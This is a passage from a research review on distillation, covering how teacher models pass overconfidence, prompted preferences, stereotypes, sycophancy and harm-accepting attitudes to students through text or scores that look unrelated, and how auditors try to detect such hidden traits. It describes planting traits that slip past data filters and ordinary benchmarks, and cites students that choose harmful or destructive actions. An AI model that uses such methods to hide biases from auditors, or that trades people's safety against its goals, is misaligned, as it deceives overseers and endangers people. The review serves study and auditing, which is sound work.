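In Zhang, Peng and colleagues' experiment, ordinary distillation raised stated confidence in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two training methods. They say that it also widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, but their own figures show the gap narrowing in all eight, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. The original models were already very overconfident. Distillation therefore pushed confidence towards certainty and left a large bias in place, but the experiment does not show that it created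 most of that bias.

Distillation did more obvious damage to the usefulness of the confidence scores. Zhang, Peng and colleagues took pairs of correct and incorrect responses and measured how often the correct one had the strictly higher confidence. For Qwen3-8B on the tool tasks, this fell from 39.6% to 8.5%. Ties count as failures, and a model that reports nearly 100% every time produces many ties. A user would learn almost nothing from its confidence. But the same measure improved in two of the four comparisons that used expert demonstrations.

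### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The repair keeps the teacher's guidance on how to answer and replaces its guidance on how confident to be. For each training question, the student writes several responses without the extra information, and an automatic checker marks them. If five out of eight are correct, the measured success rate is 0.625. This number replaces the confidence statement in both the student's response and the teacher's context. Distillation then proceeds as before.

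As the table shows, this almost eliminated the gap on the tool tasks without lowering accuracy. On the science questions it overcorrected, leaving the student 12 points underconfident. One possible reason is that the student kept improving, so success rates measured early in training were too low for the finished model. With another training method, the repair reduced the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's overconfidence on the science questions only from 31.9 points to 22.7.

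Methods that penalise overconfidence through reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers) reduce accuracy more than repairing distillation does. On the science questions, two of these methods scored 65.8% and 61.6%, compared with 74.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Repaired distillation scored 80.3%, compared with 80.6% for the same form of distillation without the repair.

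The repair also partly carried over to a new subject, chemistry. With the repair, Qwen3-8B trained on the tool tasks had a calibration error of 0.358 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.599 after ordinary distillation. This error is the typical difference between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar stated confidence, so 0.358 is still high.

The repair shows that a developer can correct overconfidence during distillation by changing the target for the few tokens that express it. The developer mainly needs a way to measure the right value, which is much easier for questions with checkable answers than for most social biases. The repair's success does not prove that the teacher's extra information caused the overconfidence, since training a model to report its measured success rate should help whatever the cause.

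### Confident wording

Overconfidence can also appear in how a model reasons. Kim and colleagues counted how often a 7-billion-parameter model used ten words that often mark doubt or checking, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The model used them 182.5 times per response on its own, but only 8.8 times when its prompt contained a full solution. They then fine-tuned the model separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. Its score on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on the responses written with a solution in the prompt, and to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses.

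All the training answers were correct, so wrong answers did not cause the fall. Kim and colleagues argue that the student learned to skip the doubts and second attempts it needs when no solution is available. The guided responses were also about a seventh as long as the unaided ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expressing less doubt from that of doing less reasoning.

Other results make the disappearance of these words of doubt a less convincing explanation. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found that their teacher did discourage such words. But when they removed or reduced the training loss on those words, the student used them about as often as before and was no more accurate. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), words of doubt became more common during ordinary self-distillation, and incorrect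 responses contained more of them than correct ones. The wording of a response is therefore a poor substitute for comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

### Which prompts carry the risk

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, proposes a rule borrowed from robotics. Giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it sees when deployed, and harmful if the student would have to assume it. By this rule, an ordinary system prompt is fairly safe because it is the same for every question, so the student can learn its effect once and apply it to all of them. A worked solution is riskier because it changes with each question, and a retrieved document or a customer's private record would be risky for the same reason.

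A mathematical result from Hossain and colleagues supports this distinction. They show that the loss a student cannot remove equals the information that the teacher's next token carries about the hidden context, beyond what the student already sees. This is zero for a fixed prompt, so a student can match the teacher exactly, and the teacher's confidence is as justified for the student as it was for the teacher.

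Experiments on accuracy support the same conclusion. In *Instruct, Not Answer*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate ordinary sentences into logical formulas. They gave the teacher either the correct formulas for each problem or a few sentences of general formatting advice, such as how to write "either A or B but not both". On datasets the students had not trained on, the general advice gave better results in seven of eight comparisons, by 4 to 17 points. The researchers chose the advice to address common mistakes on these datasets, so less targeted advice might not work as well.

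Short hints can also replace solutions in mathematics. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions of about 660 tokens with hints of 18 to 39 tokens that named a method, described the problem or gave its category. With the best hints, a student with 4 billion parameters scored 1.4 points higher than with full solutions, and one with 8 billion scored 1.6 points higher. A student with 1.7 billion did slightly better with the full solutions.

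Much of the improvement may not depend on the extra information. Zhang, Chow and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with a teacher that used extended reasoning while the student answered directly. When tested with extended reasoning switched on, the student gained 1.8 points if the teacher had seen no solution and 3.1 if it had seen a polished one, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The gain was 1.7 points when the teacher had seen the answer to a different problem. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, likewise found that it mostly did not matter whether a larger model's worked solution reached the right answer.

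A developer may therefore be able to leave the answer out of the teacher's prompt with little loss, which would remove the main reason for the teacher's extra confidence. However, none of these comparisons of hints and solutions measured confidence, so it is not yet known whether the student would be better calibrated. For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes whether calibration transfers to smaller students as largely untested.

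A fixed prompt can still cause overconfidence if it is an instruction to sound confident. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the researchers told five models to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 correct responses it had produced this way. All five then did worse on AIME 2024. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, solved 13 of the 30 problems, down from 24.

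## A prompted liking for owls that passes through number sequences

In the cases so far, the training text was obviously related to the prompt. Safety prompts produced refusals, and medical prompts produced answers to medical questions. A student can also learn a prompted preference from text that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who first posted this result in 2025, called it subliminal learning.

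Researchers used a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as the same model as the teacher and never saw the prompt about owls. Yet when the researchers asked for its favourite animal, it usually named the owl.

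The final version appeared in the journal *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of a prompted GPT-4.1 teacher named its favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Training on a model's output therefore does not create the preference by itself. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

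Cloud and colleagues also tested whether the lists revealed the animal, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Other language models that read the lists could not identify it, and neither could models with hundreds or thousands of the lists in their prompts, so the preference came only with training. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect. A developer who inspected such a dataset, or filtered it for mentions of owls, would find nothing to remove.

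### Context distillation on unrelated questions

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) points out that this experiment is a special case of context distillation. It is unusual only in its questions, which all ask for numbers. The loss doesn't constrain the student on other inputs, so a student could match the teacher perfectly on these questions and still have no preference for owls. It is therefore puzzling that students so often acquire one.

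The prompt does change the numbers slightly. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on number lists it had written while its prompt told it to love a particular animal. The model predicted these lists better under that prompt (average loss 0.410) than under its default prompt (0.516). They also prove that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no prompt lets the model predict the lists better than the one that produced them.

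Their method, SALVE, uses this fact to work backwards from the lists to the prompt. It first trains a "soft prompt", a set of numbers that takes the place of a written system prompt. It then asks the model to put the soft prompt into words, and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

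SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had given two Llama 3 models very little preference for it under standard training. The preference appeared when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. It also appeared when they trained only the table that converts tokens into the model's internal numbers. A dataset that doesn't change a student under one training method may therefore still give it a bias under another.

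### How far the two models must match

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and the student were the same model. They argue mathematically that if the two start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition on small models with 160 million parameters, using teachers that had learned their preference through training. They varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data and other properties, and compared each student with control students. These are some of the results for number lists:

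| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect is a rise in the probability of the teacher's favourite animal. It does not strictly require a shared base model, but it is usually tiny without one. There were rare exceptions, including a rise of 61 points in a student with different starting weights and data order.

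Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation, where the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher scored it. This needed fewer training steps than the number lists, because the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities at every token. Filtering the text cannot block this transfer, because the bias is in those probabilities, which cover animal names even where the text contains none. When the researchers removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, transfer fell sharply, though not to zero.

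### One activation direction at both ends

A prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, so the argument about weights moving towards the teacher's does not directly explain its influence. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the prompt acts mainly by adding one activation direction to the teacher's internal state, and that the student learns to add a similar direction without the prompt. They measured the two directions as follows:

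v_teacher = average over x of [ h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

v_student = average over x of [ h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x) ]

Here h is the model's internal state just before it starts its reply, and x is a request for numbers. The first direction is the average effect of the prompt, and the second is the average effect of the training. As training went on, the student's internal state shifted further along v_teacher. It shifted little in this direction in students trained on lists from an unprompted teacher.

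Blank and colleagues then kept the prompt that expressed love for an animal but removed v_teacher from the teacher's internal state while it wrote its lists. Students trained on these lists acquired almost none of the preference. In the reverse experiment, the researchers left out the prompt and added v_teacher to an ordinary model. Students trained on this model's lists did acquire the preference.

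Interventions on the student gave a similar but weaker result. Adding v_student to the untrained model made it name the animal more often. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed over half of the preference, but a good deal remained. Blank and colleagues claim only that a single direction explains most of the effect.

Their account also explains how training on numbers can pass on a preference for an animal. Adding a direction to a model has effects related to the direction's meaning, such as more talk about owls, and side effects specific to that model, such as slightly different choices of numbers. Filtering removes the related effects but leaves the side effects, and a student that learns the direction from them also picks up the liking for owls. The side effects would be different in another model, which would explain why transfer usually requires the teacher and student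 to share a base model.

The account predicts that a preference is more likely to transfer if adding the animal's direction makes the untrained model name that animal. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For four of them, including frogs and giraffes, adding the direction had no effect, and students did not acquire those preferences from number lists either. Across all 16 animals, the direction's effect and the students' acquisition of the preference had a correlation of about 0.75.

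One direction may not be enough for more complicated traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a student that became better at counting letters after training on unrelated data. The best single direction raised the model's accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, but the student reached 59.8%.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA to train the student. LoRA limits the change to each weight matrix to a small number of directions, and that number is called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that this limit causes the effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B at many ranks and found that transfer was strong at intermediate ranks but weak at low and high ones. Transfer was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning. Blank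 and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) later traced the rise and fall to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

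However, full fine-tuning did transfer the preference when Feng and colleagues used 500,000 lists, so LoRA is not necessary for transfer. Tang and colleagues had also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in much smaller models.

Researchers also disagreed about whether transfer depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent, and concluded that the optimiser must rescale updates for each parameter separately, as Adam does. Otherwise, they argued, a few parameters with very large gradients drown out the weak signal. But Feng and colleagues got transfer from plain gradient descent when they used 100,000 different lists and a much higher learning rate. They got none when they trained for the same number of steps on 10,000 repeated lists.

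Feng and colleagues explain these results by regularisation, which means limiting how freely a model can fit its training data. A low rank and a penalty on large weight changes both do this, and more data has a similar effect because it makes memorising every example harder. Under these constraints, the student's training favours a simple change that accounts for many lists at once, and a general liking for cats may be simpler than thousands of separate facts about numbers. This is still a hypothesis, since nobody has an independent measure of how simple a bias is. Whatever the explanation, LoRA and weight penalties both strengthened the hidden preference in these experiments, although developers often use them to limit side effects.

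### The system prompt at test time

Another finding from Nief and colleagues is more awkward for anyone testing a model. They trained students on number lists from a teacher that loved wolves, using one of three ordinary system prompts that did not mention wolves. They then tested each student under all three. With LoRA at rank 32, the students mentioned wolves at these rates:

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
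|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen prompt | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts differ only in the names of the assistant and the company that created it. A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves almost every time under that prompt but almost never under the Qwen prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched off the trained changes at only the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect disappeared.

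Changing the system prompt can therefore remove a bias from a model's answers while leaving it in the weights. This isn't a dependable correction, because the bias returns with the original prompt. For the same reason, an auditor should test a model under the system prompt used in its training, if the developer will reveal it.

Whether the preference shows also depends on the prompt. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests. They recommend testing with both kinds of prompt.

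### Whether the signal has any meaning

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the signal in the number sequences is non-semantic, the product of accidental connections in the teacher's weights. The student can pick it up because its weights contain the same accidental connections. A semantic signal would depend on meaning, as when a model that loves cats writes more nines because people say that cats have nine lives.

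Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a transfer that depends on meaningful connections, because it blurs them, and strengthen one that depends on accidental connections, because it creates more of them. With noise, the preference rose 1.9 times as much in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as much in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the non-semantic account but doesn't settle it, because they tried only one version of the test and acknowledge that accidental connections may not drive the effect in unaltered models.

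Blank and colleagues could accept much of this, because their account also relies on side effects specific to one model. The direct conflict is over what a student learns from a prompted teacher. Hadley and Gultepe compared prompted teachers with teachers biased by an added direction. Students of the teachers with an added direction learned to add the same direction at the same layer. Students of prompted teachers came to prefer the animal at least as strongly, but their internal changes barely resembled the animal's direction.

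The disagreement may come partly from the choice of direction. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe measured how a request such as "Tell me about cats" differed from the same request about other animals. A student could match the first direction without matching the second.

This does not explain their other test, in which they froze the model and trained only a single added direction on the number lists. The resulting model had no reliable preference for the animal when the lists came from prompted teachers, but it had a stronger preference than an ordinary LoRA student when they came from teachers biased by a direction. The single-direction account therefore has good support in Qwen2.5-7B, where removing the direction from the teacher stopped the transfer, but it may not hold for every model.

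The teams disagree about which models are susceptible. Hadley and Gultepe report that Llama 3.1 8B adopted the teacher's animal almost completely. Nief and colleagues found no effect in that model, and Hu and colleagues found very little with standard training. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists and the others used 10,000, which could explain the difference if Feng and colleagues are right that the amount of data matters.

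Other evidence suggests that the preference passes partly through a slight excess of certain numbers and partly through their order or context, and that the balance varies between models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in their Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models.

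*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes students that took on a trait similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. This fits poorly with Hadley and Gultepe's suggestion that the prompt affects the numbers almost at random, so that similar prompts need not produce similar lists. But it doesn't refute the suggestion, because a student might recover the right trait from a meaningless signal and then favour related answers because its own concepts overlap.

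### A topic without the attitude

Most of these studies used teachers prompted to love something, so they could not show whether students picked up the liking or only the topic. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, added teachers prompted to hate cats. Students of these teachers named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of teachers prompted to love cats and 8% for the original model. An image generator also drew more cats when it used either kind of student to interpret written requests.

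The attitude passed to the students in some cases. Students of teachers that loved crimson named it as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of teachers that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9% and 0%.

This matters for prompts that try to correct a bias. An instruction not to favour a brand still names the brand, and a student model might pick up the topic more readily than the instruction to be impartial about it. Amjith and colleagues did not test such instructions, so this is only a possibility. A developer could check for it by counting how often the distilled model mentions the brand when responding on unrelated subjects.

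### Preference data selected with a prompt

The teacher in the number experiments writes new text, whereas Logit-Linear Selection uses the teacher only to select from existing preference data of the kind used in DPO. It selects pairs of answers where a chosen system prompt would make the teacher favour the preferred answer more strongly. A student then trains on these pairs with DPO, without the prompt.

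Hu and colleagues used the method to select examples from a public dataset, with one prompt calling for extreme sycophancy and another for malicious behaviour. They trained the teacher model and four unrelated models on the selected examples. Both traits were stronger in the resulting models than in the original models or in models trained on random selections from the same dataset.

The spread to unrelated models is an important difference from the number lists. A theory that Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* offers an explanation. It approximates a model's log-probability for an answer as a product of two lists of numbers:

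log p(answer | question, prompt) ≈ ψ(prompt) · φ(question, answer)

The first list, ψ, represents the behaviour that the prompt calls for. The second, φ, represents the question and answer, and is roughly the same across families of models. If one model's prompt favours certain answers, training another model on those answers will therefore push it towards similar behaviour. Each answer has a very small effect, but the effects add up over a large dataset.

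This can work without anyone writing a flattering answer. Ordinary preference data could in principle make a model more sycophantic if the selection happened to correlate with sycophancy, though the experiments used selections designed to have that effect. For almost all the students, SALVE recovered a prompt describing the trait in at least one of three attempts. It almost never did so on the random selections.

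*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related effect in reinforcement learning, where a student model picks up traits from a judge model through the judge's scores, without training on any text the judge wrote. The transfer appeared for only some combinations of trait and student.

### Social biases in harmless-looking text

Cho and colleagues tested whether stories, code and mathematical solutions can carry stereotypes about religion, race, gender and poverty from a teacher model to its students. The teacher wrote them under a prompt that stated a stereotype as fact. The researchers then removed any text that mentioned the stereotyped group, including indirect references detected by another language model. They tested the students on ambiguous questions whose only correct answer was "unknown", and calculated a bias score that rises when a model picks the stereotyped answer.

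Training on the stories raised the average score by 25 points in a Llama model, 20 in a Mistral model and 16 in an OLMo model. Training on code raised it by 8 points on average, and training on mathematics had no meaningful effect, perhaps because a fixed solution leaves little room for variation. The figures for stories and code use each model's highest score from several points in training, so they overstate the typical effect. General ability hardly changed, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

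A prompt alone was not enough to produce these results. Students became more biased only when the researchers had first weakened the teacher's safety training. When that training was intact, students became slightly less biased. Bias also increased more when the teacher and student came from the same model family. Data from a teacher in its own family raised the Mistral student's bias score by 19 points, while data from a Llama teacher raised it by 7. The Llama data lowered the OLMo student's score by 3.

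Stereotypes also transferred far more easily than their opposites. In free-form answers, prompts stating stereotypes increased the share of responses biased in the intended direction by 26 to 62 percentage points, but prompts stating the reverse increased it by only 2 to 5 points. Cho and colleagues suggest that training strengthens associations a model already has from pretraining. If so, distilling a counter-stereotype through unrelated text would be a weak way to correct a bias.

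They also tried to screen the datasets. Their test measures whether a biased statement in the prompt makes a dataset more probable than neutral statements of the same form do. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all the religious cases but only one of six gender cases. To use the test, a developer must already suspect a particular bias.

### Finding a preference that rarely shows

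Often the auditor has only the finished model and doesn't know what bias to look for. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Distill to Detect*. They prompted Llama 3.2 3B to favour either owls or the soft drink Fanta, then moved the preference into the weights using on-policy context distillation on unrelated questions.

During this training, the model began naming owls or Fanta in answer to direct questions before it mentioned them elsewhere. Talaei and colleagues saved a version from this interval, when the preference was strong but confined to its own topic. They then had Petri, an AI agent that questions other models, look for an unknown preference in 30 sessions. Petri identified the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

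The detection method trains a copy that can reproduce only part of the suspect model's behaviour. The copy is the original model, from before it acquired the bias, with its weights unchanged and a short prefix added. The prefix consists of learned internal states, which the model processes much as it would text at the start of a conversation. Training adjusts the prefix until the copy's probabilities are as close as possible to the suspect's on 5,000 ordinary requests. The prefix has about 4 million adjustable numbers, compared with 3 billion in the model.

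Petri then questioned the model with the prefix attached. Talaei and colleagues also made copies with LoRA and by training all the weights, and repeated the whole experiment with Qwen3-4B. The table gives the share of sessions in which Petri identified the preference:

| Preference and model | Suspect model | Copy by full training | Copy by LoRA | Copy by prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 17% | 10% | 70% |
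| Fanta, Llama 3.2 3B | 33% | 47% | 47% | 100% |
| Owls, Qwen3-4B | 12% | 23% | 7% | 40% |
| Fanta, Qwen3-4B | 8% | 3% | 7% | 47% |

The prefix helped in every case. But on Qwen3-4B most sessions still missed the preference, so an auditor would need to run several and take even a single detection seriously. A second auditing agent was less successful on the Llama models, but the prefix also raised its success rate, from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta.

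### Why a small prefix exposes the bias

Talaei and colleagues divide the difference between the suspect model and the original into two parts. One is the preference, which makes the same few words more likely on many different prompts. The other is the many small, scattered changes that came with the training. On unrelated prompts, these scattered changes happen to cancel the preference and keep it out of the model's answers. A small prefix cannot reproduce the whole difference, so it reproduces the consistent preference and leaves out much of what cancelled it.

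They measure the result with a ratio:

Amplification = 1 − (effect of the omitted changes on the biased words) / (net effect in the suspect model)

Suppose that on a question about holidays, the preference raises the model's internal score for "owl" by 2.0 and the scattered changes lower it by 1.9. The net increase is only 0.1, so the model hardly ever mentions owls. A copy that omits all the scattered changes has an amplification of 1 − (−1.9/0.1), or 20, so its score for "owl" rises by the full 2.0. A copy with enough capacity to reproduce both parts has an amplification of 1, and the preference is as hard to detect in it as in the suspect.

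The measurements fit this explanation. In the owl model, the eight strongest components of the difference contained 86% of the preference but only 51% of the total change. Talaei and colleagues also tried prefixes with lengths equivalent to 4 to 64 tokens, and the preference was strongest at 16. Shorter prefixes could not capture all of the preference, and longer ones began to copy the scattered changes too.

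But limited capacity isn't the whole explanation. The researchers tried LoRA copies of every size from rank 1 to rank 256 on the Fanta model, and Petri never identified the preference in more than 47% of sessions. They think the prefix also helps because it acts on the model the same way the original system prompt did. If they are right, the method is especially suited to biases that came from a prompt. They warn that it may work less well on biases from poisoned data or direct weight edits, because those biases could be spread across many more components.

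The wording of the prompt made little difference. When Talaei and colleagues used prompts that described owls or Fanta without naming them, the prefix raised detection to 100% in both cases, from 20% and 30%. With a much longer description of 272 tokens, detection was 97%.

They also used reinforcement learning to train an owl model further on mathematics problems. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, but the model still named owls in 92% of answers about favourite animals, down from 94%. With a prefix, Petri identified the preference in 28 of 30 sessions (93%), compared with about 27% of sessions for the other kinds of copy. Later training on an unrelated task therefore did not remove the distilled preference or prevent the method from exposing it.

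The method needs the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, which many companies don't give to customers. An auditor with access to the weights could instead use the approach of Amjith and colleagues, who translated the changes in a student's weights directly into words. This identified the trait of nearly every student they had trained on number lists.

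## Students of teachers whose bias was trained in

Many teachers have biases that came from their own training rather than from a prompt. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) built such teachers and had them teach only science, to test whether students would also pick up the teachers' attitude to harming people.

### Two teachers with opposite leanings

The main teachers were trained from the same model, Qwen3-32B. Tang and Yen used another AI model to write 22 unfinished sentences about decisions at work, each with two possible endings. One begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to finish it by holding the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher by treating 2% as low enough to proceed. During training, the researchers pushed each teacher's internal state towards the opposite ending, so the teacher had to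 learn its own ending firmly enough to give it despite the push.

They measured the result on ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The original model avoided the harmful option in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%. General ability and compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly, so common tests would not have detected the difference.

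A control teacher learned only formatting habits, such as putting the date before the title, and its harm avoidance stayed close to the original at 48.6%. This check was necessary because in an early pilot, where the teachers learned to agree or disagree with statements, a control with no safety content had shown 68% of the biased teacher's shift when the models answered without reasoning first. Dang, Xie and Younis found a similar problem in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026). In one test, training raised the rate at which their biased student chose a destructive action from 1.2% to 35.5%, but the rate also rose to 6.9% in a control student that shared only the data format.

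### What the students learned from science answers

The teachers answered science and technology questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had got right at least once, which left 6,943, and took one correct answer from each teacher. The answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B, an older model from the teacher's developer, Ministral-8B from the company Mistral, and Granite-4.1-8B from IBM. Separate copies of each learned from the original model, the harm-accepting teacher and the harm-avoiding teacher. Their rates of harm avoidance were:

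| Student | Before distillation | Taught by the original model | Taught by the harm-accepting teacher | Taught by the harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

Students of the two biased teachers differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 23.5 for Granite and 15.2 for Ministral. Two further training runs gave gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The first run gave the largest gap for both Qwen2.5-7B and Granite, but the gap was in the same direction in every run.

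The harm-accepting teacher's bias is visible only when its students are compared with students of the original model. A developer who compared each student only with the same model before distillation would probably have missed it. Learning from the original model raised harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points, and this general rise hid the harm-accepting teacher's influence. Ministral and Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before.

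The science lessons themselves worked. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on new science questions rose from 36.5% to between 55% and 58%, depending on the teacher.

Learning from the harm-avoiding teacher also made students more cautious when nobody was in danger. In scenarios where only property was at stake, Qwen2.5-7B chose the practical option 93.5% of the time before training and 85.4% afterwards, so it had become more cautious in general, not just better at protecting people.

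How often the students complied with harmful requests did not vary consistently with their teacher. This is unsurprising, because the two biased teachers hardly differed in compliance either. Refusal tests can therefore miss a bias in how a model weighs harm against other goals.

Some of the difference carried over to tool use. In one test, a safe tool keeps failing while the pressure to finish a job grows, and a harmful tool is available. When the harmful tool had an openly harmful name, Granite used it in 74.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and in 68.1% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. This result depends on how the researchers score unfinished scenarios.

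### Mistral teachers and on-policy training

Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The harm avoidance of these teachers differed by 26.8 points, close to the 31.4 points between the Qwen teachers. Their students differed by only 13.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. A close relationship between teacher and student does not explain the pattern, since Ministral picked up less from the Mistral teachers than from the Qwen ones. Tang and Yen did not find the cause, and two teacher models are too few to show which result is typical.

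In an on-policy version, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite acquired the bias from the Qwen teachers' scores alone. On average over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 28.4% of the time with scores from the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with scores from the harm-avoiding one. The figures for Granite were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than the off-policy ones, though the training settings also differed.

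For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-accepting teacher produced almost the whole on-policy gap, because training on scores from the original model gave 35.5%. The harm-avoiding teacher had a smaller bias to pass on, since training had raised its harm avoidance by less than 6 points and lowered the harm-accepting teacher's by almost 26. But the size of a teacher's bias is a poor predictor of its effect. In the off-policy experiment, the copy of Qwen2.5-7B taught by the harm-avoiding teacher scored 13 points higher than the copy taught by the original model.

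### Whether a trained-in bias spreads further

Prompted preferences for owls and other animals rarely spread between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also describes much weaker transfer across models than within one. The results for Granite therefore suggest that a trained-in bias may spread further than a prompted one.

Other experiments suggest that how a teacher gets its bias affects how strongly the bias transfers. Morgulis and Hewitt, in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), trained an activation direction for a preference and added it to the teacher while it wrote. They describe this as a stronger form of subliminal learning. When Feng and colleagues repeated the method, 10,000 number lists passed on the preference even with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had barely worked with prompted teachers at a similar scale. In the small models Tang and colleagues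 studied, transfer ranged from weak to strong when only the teacher's training settings changed.

However, Tang and Yen did not test a teacher prompted to accept harm, and they used worked answers instead of number lists. Either difference could explain why the bias in their study reached unrelated models. Prompted traits can also cross between model families if there is enough data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted a Qwen model to identify as GPT, removed all mentions of the name from its output, and trained a Gemma model on what remained. After 100,000 examples, the Gemma model ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

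Unintended biases may also pass from teacher to student. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports stereotyped responses in 10.5% of cases from models distilled from reasoning teachers, compared with 4.9% from ordinary instruction-tuned models. This comparison alone doesn't show how much bias the students inherited and how much distillation created.

### Divergence tokens

Tang and Yen looked for the bias in individual tokens, using an idea that Simon Schrodi and colleagues had developed for number lists. They gave both biased teachers the same partial answer and recorded which token each ranked most likely to come next. A token is a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer ranks it first and the other teacher ranks a different token first. Schrodi and colleagues had found that a hidden preference was transmitted mostly through a small number of these tokens. When they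 left those tokens out of the training loss, the preference largely failed to transfer.

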